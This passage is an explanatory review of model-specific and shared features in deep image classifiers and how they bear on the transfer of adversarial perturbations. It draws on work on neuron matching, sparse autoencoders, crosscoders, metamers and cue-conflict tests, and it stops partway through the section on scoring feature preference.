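# Model-specific and model-agnostic features in deep image classifiers, feature preference, and the transfer of attacks

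## What are features, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Two networks trained on the same pictures can be about equally accurate and still rely on different evidence. A piece of evidence, or feature, is model-specific if only one of the networks compared has or uses it, and model-agnostic if all of them have it and use it in a similar way. Many pictures contain several features that would each be enough to give the right answer. A network's feature preference is its tendency to decide by one of these features over another.

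Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from work on attacks. A small, deliberate change to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label, and a change that an attacker develops on one network sometimes works on another that the attacker never had access to. A natural explanation is that both networks use the feature that the change disturbs.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters a network as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. Each layer of the network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

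Most layers in a convolutional network consist of small filters. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), works through the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours. At each position, the filter multiplies the 75 numbers beneath it by its 75 weights and adds up the results. Sliding it across a 32-by-32 image gives a 28-by-28 grid of activations, which measure how well each spot matches the filter's pattern. After training, filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a certain angle or to pairs of opposing colours, and those in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

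The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses an operation called self-attention to mix information among all the patches in every layer. Convolutional layers are designed to combine information from nearby positions, whereas a vision transformer must learn almost entirely from data which patches are next to each other. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the first self-attention layer of a vision transformer with the early layers of a ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network. The parts of the layer that drew on nearby patches were most similar to the ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily for parts that drew on patches farther away. This gives some reason to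 expect that one design has features the other lacks.

### A feature as a function of the image

Researchers have used the word "feature" for a single neuron, a direction in activation space, and a visible part such as an ear. Neurons are a doubtful choice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most activated a single neuron with those that most activated a random weighted mixture of neurons, and found that the mixtures picked out groups of similar-looking images just as readily.

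Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a definition that does not depend on any one network's wiring. Take a task with two classes, say dogs and trucks. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label ($+1$ for a dog, $-1$ for a truck), and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution from which the pairs of image and label come. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a real number. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues rescale each one so that its average over $\mathcal{D}$ is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is then *ρ-useful*, for a number $\rho > 0$, if

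$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs from $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label, so the average measures how well the feature indicates the class, up to a maximum of 1. If $f$ measures furriness and averages 0.8 on dogs and −0.8 on trucks, its usefulness is 0.8.

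A useful feature is also *γ-robustly useful*, for a number $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the image, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\inf$ means we take the most harmful of these changes. Suppose the allowed changes can shift furriness by at most 0.3 in either direction. Its worst-case usefulness is then 0.5, so it is a robust feature. Suppose a faint ripple in the pixels is also 0.8-useful, but the same changes can shift it by 2. Its worst-case usefulness is −1.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from using the ripple.

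In the same framework a classifier is a weighted vote among features:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big),$$

where $F$ is the classifier's set of features, $w_f$ the weight of each, $b$ a constant, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ the sign of the total. For a deep network, $F$ is the set of activations in the last layer but one. Two networks can therefore differ in what their sets contain, or hold the same features and weight them differently. The two formulas for usefulness, on the other hand, mention no network at all. They describe the data. That a feature is useful and non-robust does not settle which networks rely on it.

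The definition also covers features that don't fit the intuition behind it. For example, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless pattern can count as useful and non-robust, even though an attack on it changes only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their experiments rule it out as the explanation of their results.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

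An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues made the first ones for deep networks by searching for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. In one set of images, changes that a person can hardly see made AlexNet, a convolutional network, label every image "ostrich".

Most later work fixes the maximum size of the change in advance. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 allows each colour value of every pixel to move by up to eight steps, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full eight steps at once.

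Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a linear function, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by ε times $n$ times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of size 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.01. The worst-case usefulness of a linear feature is therefore its ordinary usefulness minus the attacker's shift (ignoring the limits of 0 and 255 on pixel values), and a feature that spreads its weight thinly over many pixels can easily be non-robust.

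Deep networks are not linear, so an attacker works from the gradient, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step: every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness, takes many smaller steps:

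$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

In this rule, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the true label $y$, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $S$ contains the changes within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and trained their network against seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven such steps can move a value by 14 levels, so without the projection it could end up outside the budget.

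They also ran the search 100,000 times on each of several images, from different random starts. The runs ended at almost the same loss but at points far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. So one image has many quite different perturbations that harm the same network about equally, and the update rule does not favour those that would also harm a second network.

### Source, target and success rate

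The attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the source model, and tries it on another, the target model. The calculation uses only the source model's gradient. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, so the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The transfer success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. The target model might have misclassified some of those images without the attack, so even a low rate can overstate the perturbation's effect.

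Szegedy and colleagues first reported transfer in deep networks in 2013. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks: two of different sizes on the first half, and one with the smaller design on the second. Perturbations that always fooled the smaller network trained on the first half also fooled the larger one on 26.2% of the images, and the network trained on the second half on 5.9%. Random noise of similar strength produced error rates of 2 to 3%. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the two transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still had almost no effect.

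Those perturbations were the smallest that worked, so they only just crossed the source's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where its classification changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far apart such boundaries lie. For one pair of MNIST networks, an image had to move 1.64 units on average, in the direction of the attack, to cross the source's boundary, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. A slightly larger perturbation will therefore usually cross both. Transfer is not inevitable, though. The paper also presents a variant of MNIST on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, even though both were vulnerable to attack.

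The transfer rates that Szegedy and colleagues report also depend on direction. Minimal perturbations succeeded 26.2% of the time from the smaller network to the larger one trained on the same half of the training data, but only 6.25% of the time in the opposite direction. Sharing features is symmetric, so a transfer rate does not directly measure how much two networks have in common, at least when the perturbations are this small. With enlarged perturbations, the rates were 98% and 96%.

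### The gap

On modern networks, the drop from source to target can be very large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred attacks under shared conditions, usually with a ResNet-50 as the source. They used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 described above. Their plain iterative attack uses the update rule of projected gradient descent but starts from the unaltered image and takes ten steps of 1.6/255. The table compares it with the one-step FGSM.

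| Network attacked | Type | Plain iterative attack | One-step FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | convolutional | 99.6% | 49.2% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 36.5% | 54.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 33.6% | 48.2% |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 17.7% | 32.8% |
| ViT | transformer | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| PiT | transformer | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Visformer | transformer | 14.4% | 18.7% |
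| Swin | transformer | 15.7% | 19.4% |

The iterative attack succeeds almost always on the ResNet-50, about a third of the time on the VGG-16 and hardly ever on the ViT. Success rates drop even more steeply for targeted attacks. One targeted attack in the benchmark produced the chosen class 100% of the time on the ResNet-50, 5.0% on the VGG-16 and 0.8% on the ViT.

Transfer rates depend on how the attack searches for a perturbation, so they don't simply measure how similar a target is to the source. In the first column of figures, every convolutional target is easier to fool than every transformer, which may reflect similarity to the source. But in the second column, FGSM does better on all seven targets, despite being much weaker on the source. The networks and their features are the same in both columns, and only the search has changed. Wang and colleagues say that the iterative attack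 overfits the source. Attacks designed for transfer do far better from the same ResNet-50 within the same budget, so perturbations that work on several networks exist, and the plain iterative attack mostly misses them.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features. By the same logic, an attack that fails to transfer has disturbed something that the target lacks or does not use. But they allow that some adversarial examples may have other causes. An attack could exploit an adversarial bug, an irregularity of one trained network that corresponds to no predictive pattern in the data. It could also disturb a feature that both networks use, but too little to change the target's prediction.

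We cannot distinguish these cases from transfer rates alone. Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that the key to transfer is to attack "the most critical, model-agnostic features", but the benchmark measures success rates, not features. If a feature counts as shared because an attack on it transferred, the claim that attacks on shared features transfer is true by definition. To find out whether the gap between 99.6% and 7.5% is due to features that only the source model uses, we need to measure the features independently of the attack.

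## When does a feature belong to one network rather than to all?

Researchers use three tests to decide whether a feature is specific to one network. They look for a counterpart in another network, test whether the two networks treat the same images as equivalent, or attack the feature and see whether the attack transfers. These tests can give opposite results for the same two networks. The results also depend on whether the networks differ in their random starting weights, architecture, training objective or data.

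### Matching neurons

The oldest method is to look for each neuron's counterpart in another network. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded each neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation images, treating each convolutional filter as one neuron, and correlated them with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together exactly.

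In the first layer, which has 96 filters, the best-matched filters had correlations near 1 with their partners, while the worst-matched reached only about 0.3. Filters matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that each also learns some rare ones that the others lack.

A neuron without a one-to-one match in another network may still carry information that both networks have. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that represents faces with six filters while another uses five. If we pair the filters one to one, the sixth gets an almost unrelated match. Li and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in different networks often span the same subspace, so the groups carry the same information along different directions.

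A small calculation shows how far this can mislead. Suppose two features, furriness $f_1$ and roundness $f_2$, vary independently and by equal amounts. Network A has one neuron for each. Network B has the neurons

$$g_1 = \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Each of A's neurons correlates with each of B's at 0.71 or −0.71, so no neuron in A clearly matches one in B. But B retains the same information, because $f_1 = (g_1+g_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and its next layer can recover furriness by adding two activations. A neuron that mixes ten such features in equal parts correlates with each at only 0.32, about as low as the worst matches in the AlexNet experiment.

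In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) looked for matching neurons across much more varied networks, five that analyse images and three that generate them. They fed 1,600 generated images to the analysing networks and correlated the maps of where in each image the neurons respond. Two neurons counted as a pair only if each was among the other's five closest matches. For each generator, they then kept the neurons that had partners in all the analysing networks and merged duplicates. This typically left about 50 concepts, including the colour red, outlines, noses and hands.

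Fifty is a small number for networks with thousands of neurons, and the share of neurons that match shrinks as networks grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters with image generators of similar size. The number of mutual best matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons give only three to five times as many matches, so the matched share falls to between a third and a half of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

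Dravid and colleagues use superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, to explain why large networks appear increasingly specific. In their mathematical model, the features that reduce the loss most each have a neuron that represents almost nothing else, and those neurons have matches in other networks. The remaining features share neurons, and each network mixes them differently. An unmatched neuron would then be a network-specific mixture of features that every network has. The model assumes that networks trained on the same data share one ranked list of features, so it shows how shared features could produce unmatched neurons, but not whether they do.

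### One dictionary for several networks

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo such mixtures. They rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 concepts for three vision transformers. The first, called simply ViT, was trained on ImageNet labels. SigLIP was trained to pair images with text, and DINOv2 was trained without labels, partly by learning to produce similar outputs for different crops of an image.

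Each network has its own encoder and its own version of the dictionary, but all three use the same 6,144 slots. For the final-layer activations $A^{(i)}$ of network $i$,

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)} .$$

The weights $W^{(i)}$ and offsets $b^{(i)}$ are learned. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero, which gives $Z$, the list of active concepts. The matrix $D^{(j)}$ contains each concept's direction in network $j$, and $\hat{A}^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction of that network's activations. Each training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations as $Z$, and reconstructs the activations of all three networks from $Z$. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, so a slot in $Z$ lowers the loss most if it has much the same meaning in every network.

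To score how widely a concept is shared, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it fires, meaning that its value passes a threshold on some patch of an image. For a given concept, let $p_i$ be the share of its firings that come from network $i$, and $M$ the number of networks. The concept's firing entropy is

$$H = \frac{p_1 \log (1/p_1) + \dots + p_M \log (1/p_M)}{\log M} .$$

With three networks, a concept that fires equally often in all of them scores 1. One that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$, and one that fires in only one scores 0. More than 1,000 concepts scored close to 1. A second group peaked at about 0.6, roughly the score for a concept shared by two networks, and few concepts scored below 0.2.

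Entropy only compares how often a concept fires in each network, so a concept could score 1 while firing on different patches in each. The co-fire proportion is a stricter measure. It is the share of the patches on which a concept fires in one network where it fires in all three. This proportion was above one half for roughly the 100 most important concepts. Overall it was 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2, much weaker sharing than the entropy scores suggest.

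Several of the concepts that fired only for DINOv2 respond to lines that converge on a vanishing point, and others respond to tilted scenes or the corners of box-shaped objects. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these concepts come from DINOv2's training on different views of the same image. SigLIP had concepts of its own that fired both for things and for the written words that name them.

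More important concepts, meaning those that contribute more to reconstructing the activations, tended to be more widely shared. The correlation between importance and the number of co-fires was 0.63, or 0.89 among concepts with more than 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation may come from how the two are measured, because a concept that fires often collects more co-fires and also has a higher average activation, which is used to calculate importance.

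### How the method can decide the answer

A joint dictionary favours shared concepts, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge, because an entry that helps to reconstruct three networks lowers the loss more than an entry that helps with one. They also trained a separate dictionary for each network and looked for close counterparts of the joint concepts (a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction). They found counterparts for 38% of the concepts in ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. Most entries therefore depend on how the dictionary was trained, so we cannot yet treat the number of shared or specific entries as the number of shared or specific features.

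Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, built a dictionary that forces networks to share entries. It adds up the encoders' values for each entry, chooses the entries with the largest totals, and makes every encoder use them. They tested it on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to captions. Concept alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder under the same test. With SPARC, 84.4% of the entries were active for all three encoders and none for only one or two. With the universal sparse autoencoder, 45.3% were active for all three, 33.6% for two and 17.7% for one. SPARC's rule prevents entries from being active for only some of the encoders, so the absence of such entries is not evidence about the encoders themselves.

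Research on language models has run into the opposite error. A crosscoder is a dictionary with one set of activations and a separate direction for each concept in each of two networks. If a concept's direction in one network has shrunk to length zero, the concept counts as specific to the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this method to compare the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot. The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, of

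$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \big),$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of concept $j$, the two $d_j$ are its directions in the base model and the chat model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model. Suppose a concept fires with strength 1, and the base model contains it with a small strength $a$. If the crosscoder gives it a direction of length $d$ in the base model, the loss is $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, the reconstruction error plus the penalty. This loss is smallest at $d = a - \lambda/2$, or at $d = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. In the second case, the concept disappears from the base model's side even though the base model contains it.

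The crosscoder can also split one concept into two entries. A shared entry with length 1 in both models adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. Two separate entries, one for each model, also add 2, so the penalty does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, labelled "chat-only" and "base-only", that pointed in exactly the same direction. They measured how well each chat-only entry explained the base model's activations and found that most of the 3,176 entries had one problem or the other. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, with no penalty on length, largely avoided both problems.

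Crosscoders without that penalty still tend to favour shared entries, because they also must reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this recovered more of the specific concepts but usually also produced more false positives. For real language models, they added a check that does not rely on the dictionary: they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a supposedly specific direction, and tested whether adding that direction changed the second model's answers in the same way. The figures from language models do not carry over to image classifiers, but the arithmetic of the penalty is the same for any two networks, and any two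 networks also need a check outside the dictionary.

### Images that one network cannot tell apart

Besides matching what networks respond to, researchers can compare which images they fail to distinguish. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one layer. They then adjusted random noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer, and called the result a model metamer. Later layers receive only that layer's output, so their activations match too, and the network gives both images the same label.

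Metamers from early layers look much like the original image. Those from the late layers of ordinary networks often look like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance. Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The 28 other networks generally could not recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained models more often, and people could usually recognise the same sets of metamers that other networks could. Feather and colleagues concluded that each ordinary network has its own invariances, meaning that some changes to an image leave its activations the same but alter those of other networks.

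The metamer preserves all the information available to the ResNet-50 from that layer onward. If another network no longer classifies it as a dog, that network must depend on something the ResNet-50's activations at that layer do not fix. It is less clear whether the ResNet-50 also has a feature of its own, because the noise may contain its evidence for "dog" in a form that the other network also detects but that other evidence outweighs.

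An image that matches the activations of several networks at once cannot depend on the blind spots of just one. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made such images, called ensemble metamers, by switching between the networks of an ensemble every ten steps. About 25 networks outside the ensemble recognised, on average, 47.7% of the metamers from layers a fifth of the way through the networks, 54.7% from halfway, and 41.9% from four fifths of the way. The rates varied by more than 20 percentage points either side of each average. In most earlier experiments, the rate for late layers was below 20%.

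The results depended heavily on which networks were in the ensemble. Metamers from four convolutional networks stayed recognisable even at late layers, but those from four transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Agreement among several transformers is therefore weak evidence that a feature is common to image classifiers in general.

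Recognition is a coarse test, because a network can give the right label to an image it represents quite differently. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used a finer test in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They fitted models that predict human brain activity in two visual areas from the activations of each of 80 pretrained classifiers, which came from 15 families such as VGG, ResNet and Swin. For each family, they made images that kept the predictions of all its members close to those for a natural photograph, and measured how much the other families' predictions changed. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated photographs, the change was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families.

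The errors also depended on direction. In one condition, images made with VGG preserved the predictions of other families fairly well, but images made with other families did not preserve VGG's. MobileNet showed the reverse. Perhaps VGG responds to most of the features the others respond to, plus additional ones, so that features would be shared in one direction only. Ono and colleagues caution that the families contain between 1 and 15 networks, so some constrain the images more than others, and that the search may be harder for some families. These general tendencies accounted for most of the pattern, since adding what was peculiar to each pair of families reduced the error in predicting transfer to new images by only 6.4%.

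Different tests of invariance can give different results. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) altered images to keep only one output steady, such as the score for "cup", while moving the representation at a chosen layer as far as possible from the original's. The deeper that layer was, the harder the resulting images were for people and other networks to recognise when they came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the easier when they came from a standard one. Metamers show different trends, perhaps because they match a whole layer and stay much closer to the original's activations.

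Matching and metamers can give opposite results. In the example of the two networks with furriness and roundness, the neurons have no clear partners, but any image with the same $f_1$ and $f_2$ as a photograph also has the same $g_1$ and $g_2$, so every metamer of network A is a metamer of network B. The reverse can happen when two networks have furriness neurons that agree on every photograph, but one of the neurons also responds to a noise pattern that never occurs in photographs. The correlation between the neurons is 1, but a search that starts from noise may find that pattern, and the other network's furriness neuron won't respond to it.

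A feature is a function of the image, and two functions can agree on all natural images but differ on attacked ones. A correlation between two networks' features on natural images may therefore be a poor predictor of how the networks respond to an attack.

### When the attack defines the feature

In research on attacks, "model-specific" often means only that a perturbation failed to transfer. Designers of attacks based on feature importance also use the term for patterns in the source model's gradients that they try to average out. Defining the term by failed transfer is circular in the same way as the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from their benchmark.

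The definition also misclassifies some shared features as model-specific. Suppose two networks both use furriness as evidence for "dog", and both score "dog" 1 point above the next class. An attack lowers furriness by 0.6. The source gives furriness a weight of 2, so its lead falls by 1.2 and its answer changes. The target gives it a weight of 1, so its lead falls by only 0.6 and its answer stays the same. By the transfer criterion, furriness is specific to the source, even though both networks use it. An attack twice as large would change both answers, and furriness would then count as shared. This could plausibly explain the early MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues, in which enlarged perturbations transferred far more often.

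A successful transfer can also be mistaken for evidence that two networks share the feature under attack. A perturbation meant to disrupt a faint ripple that only the source network uses might blur an edge that the target network relies on, and the attack would then transfer.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to identify the feature before they attack it. They could match it between networks, or build images in which they control it. They would then check whether the perturbation changes the feature in the source network, then whether it changes the corresponding activations in the target, and finally whether it changes the target's answer. The definition of usefulness by Ilyas and colleagues helps with the first step because it refers only to the data. Even researchers who test for adversarial bugs, by finding perturbations that fool one network but not an ensemble of similar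 ones, need to check separately whether those perturbations contain a predictive feature.

Metamers reveal the opposite kind of error from adversarial attacks, so they cannot stand in for attacks. A metamer is a change that people notice but the network does not respond to, while an adversarial example changes the network's response and is hardly noticeable to people. In 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation (0.31) between robustness to attack and how well people recognised the networks' metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the metamers of one were far more recognisable. These results concern robustness rather than transfer, but they give no reason to expect metamers to predict which attacks transfer.

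### Seeds, architectures, objectives and data

The studies also compare networks that differ in very different ways.

| Study | How the networks differ | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | random starting weights | correlation between neurons | first-layer matches range from near 1 to about 0.3 |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | training objective and data | one dictionary for all | over 1,000 of 6,144 concepts fire about equally often in all three |
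| Lukas and colleagues | mainly architecture | recognition of ensemble metamers | 41.9% for late layers |
| Ono and colleagues | mainly architecture | change in predicted brain responses | 0.087 within a family, 0.413 between families |
| Dravid and colleagues | architecture, objective and data | mutual best matches between neurons | matched share falls as networks grow |

Whether a feature counts as specific or shared depends on which networks we compare. For example, a feature can be common to every ResNet-50, whatever the starting weights, and absent from every vision transformer. The number of networks also matters, because adding one can remove features from the set they all share but never add any. Many concepts in the universal dictionary fire mainly in two of the three networks, so they are neither specific to one network nor common to all.

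Few of these comparisons isolate a single cause. DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT differ in both their training objectives and their training images, and either could explain DINOv2's sensitivity to perspective. The cleanest comparisons are between networks that differ only in their seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. These comparisons also raise the question of why two networks with the same architecture, data and objective would learn different features.

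In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) assume that each class has several features, called views, any of which is enough to recognise it. For cars, these might be wheels and headlights. Most pictures of cars show both, but some show only one.

At the start of training, the random weights happen to respond slightly more to one view, say wheels. The updates strengthen a view faster the more strongly the network already responds to it, so the small lead grows. Soon the network classifies every picture with wheels correctly and with high confidence. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, so once that probability reaches 0.99, these pictures contribute almost nothing to further learning. Only the few pictures that show headlights alone still produce a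 large loss, and the network memorises their incidental details instead of learning headlights as a general feature.

Suppose that out of 1,000 new pictures of cars, 800 show both wheels and headlights, 100 show only wheels and 100 show only headlights. A network that has learned only wheels recognises 900, as does a network with another seed that has learned only headlights, but they disagree on 200 pictures. If we average their scores, the combined model can recognise all 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a result of this form for a simplified network with one hidden layer: a single network fails on about half of the pictures that show only one view, and a large enough ensemble fails on almost none. They also prove that one network can learn nearly all the views if it is trained to imitate the ensemble's scores. So in their model, a network that misses a feature has the capacity to learn it,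 and misses it because of how training went.

This account explains why averaging networks trained from different seeds usually improves accuracy. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that some filters have no close match in another network, though networks that mixed the same features differently across their neurons would also produce this result. The proof depends on its assumptions about the data and the network, and real classifiers may learn more than one view of each class. The proof does show that a feature can be specific to one seed even though it is predictive, present in the data and learnable by every network compared. An attack on the wheels would then fool the first network but not the second, without exploiting any bug.

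### Having a feature and using it

Two networks can have the same features but weight them differently, as the weighted vote of Ilyas and colleagues allows. In the multi-view account, by contrast, a network either learns a feature or fails to. Matching and dictionaries are mainly used to find which features a network has. The universal dictionary includes an importance score, but it measures how much a concept contributes to the activations, and a concept can contribute a lot to the activations while having little effect on the label.

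The clearest demonstration comes from language models. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied small models that learn from a stronger teacher, which scores each word the student writes. They used a crosscoder without the misleading length penalty to compare each student before and after training, with three teachers. No feature that had fired at least ten times disappeared, and no new one appeared. Two of the teachers had a few dozen features of their own, and the students acquired none of them. Training instead changed how the students used the features they already shared with the teacher. With one teacher, for example, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often afterwards.

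Changing how a model uses its existing features can be enough to alter its performance. Yu and colleagues first trained one student on the teacher's own solutions, which added no features either. After distillation, that student averaged 22.0% on three sets of mathematics problems, against 17.6% for a student without this preparation. They then adjusted the second student's features to match the first's pattern of use, without changing its weights, and its accuracy came close to the first's. The same adjustment to randomly shuffled features had no such effect.

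The same can happen in an image classifier. Let furriness be +1 for a dog and −1 for a truck, and let outline be +1 for a dog's shape and −1 for a truck's. One network gives furriness a weight of 2 and outline a weight of 1, and a second network swaps these weights. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, both networks compute a total of +3 and output "dog". For a picture of a truck covered in fur, the first computes +1 and outputs "dog", while the second computes −1 and outputs "truck".

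## Which features does a classifier prefer when several would do?

In a cue-conflict image, such as the picture of the furry truck, two features indicate different classes, so the label a network assigns shows which feature it relies on more. Photographs are poorly suited to such tests because nobody knows exactly how well furriness or outline predicts the label in a large collection, or what else varies with them. Many researchers therefore draw the features themselves, train networks on images in which two or more features predict the label, and test them on images in which those features disagree.

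### How to score a conflict

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict form of this design, in which every feature predicts the training label perfectly. Suppose the training images show red circles (class 1), green squares (class 2) and blue triangles (class 3). A network can reach 100% training accuracy by colour alone or by shape alone. The test set contains all nine combinations of colour and shape. A network that relies on colour assigns a red square to class 1, while one that relies on shape assigns it to class 2.

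With 100 test images of each combination, colour and shape agree in 300 images and conflict in 600. Suppose a network outputs the colour's class on 420 of the 600, the shape's class on 120, and the remaining class on 60. Its colour score is then 70% and its shape score 20%. A common variant leaves out the 60 outputs that match neither feature, which raises the colour score to 420/540, or 78%. Scimeca and colleagues use a third score, unbiased accuracy, which covers all nine combinations. If the network labels the 300 agreeing images correctly, its unbiased accuracy is 720/900, or 80%, for colour and 420/900, or 47%, for shape. A network that ignored shape would still score 33% for shape, because the two features agree in a third of the images.

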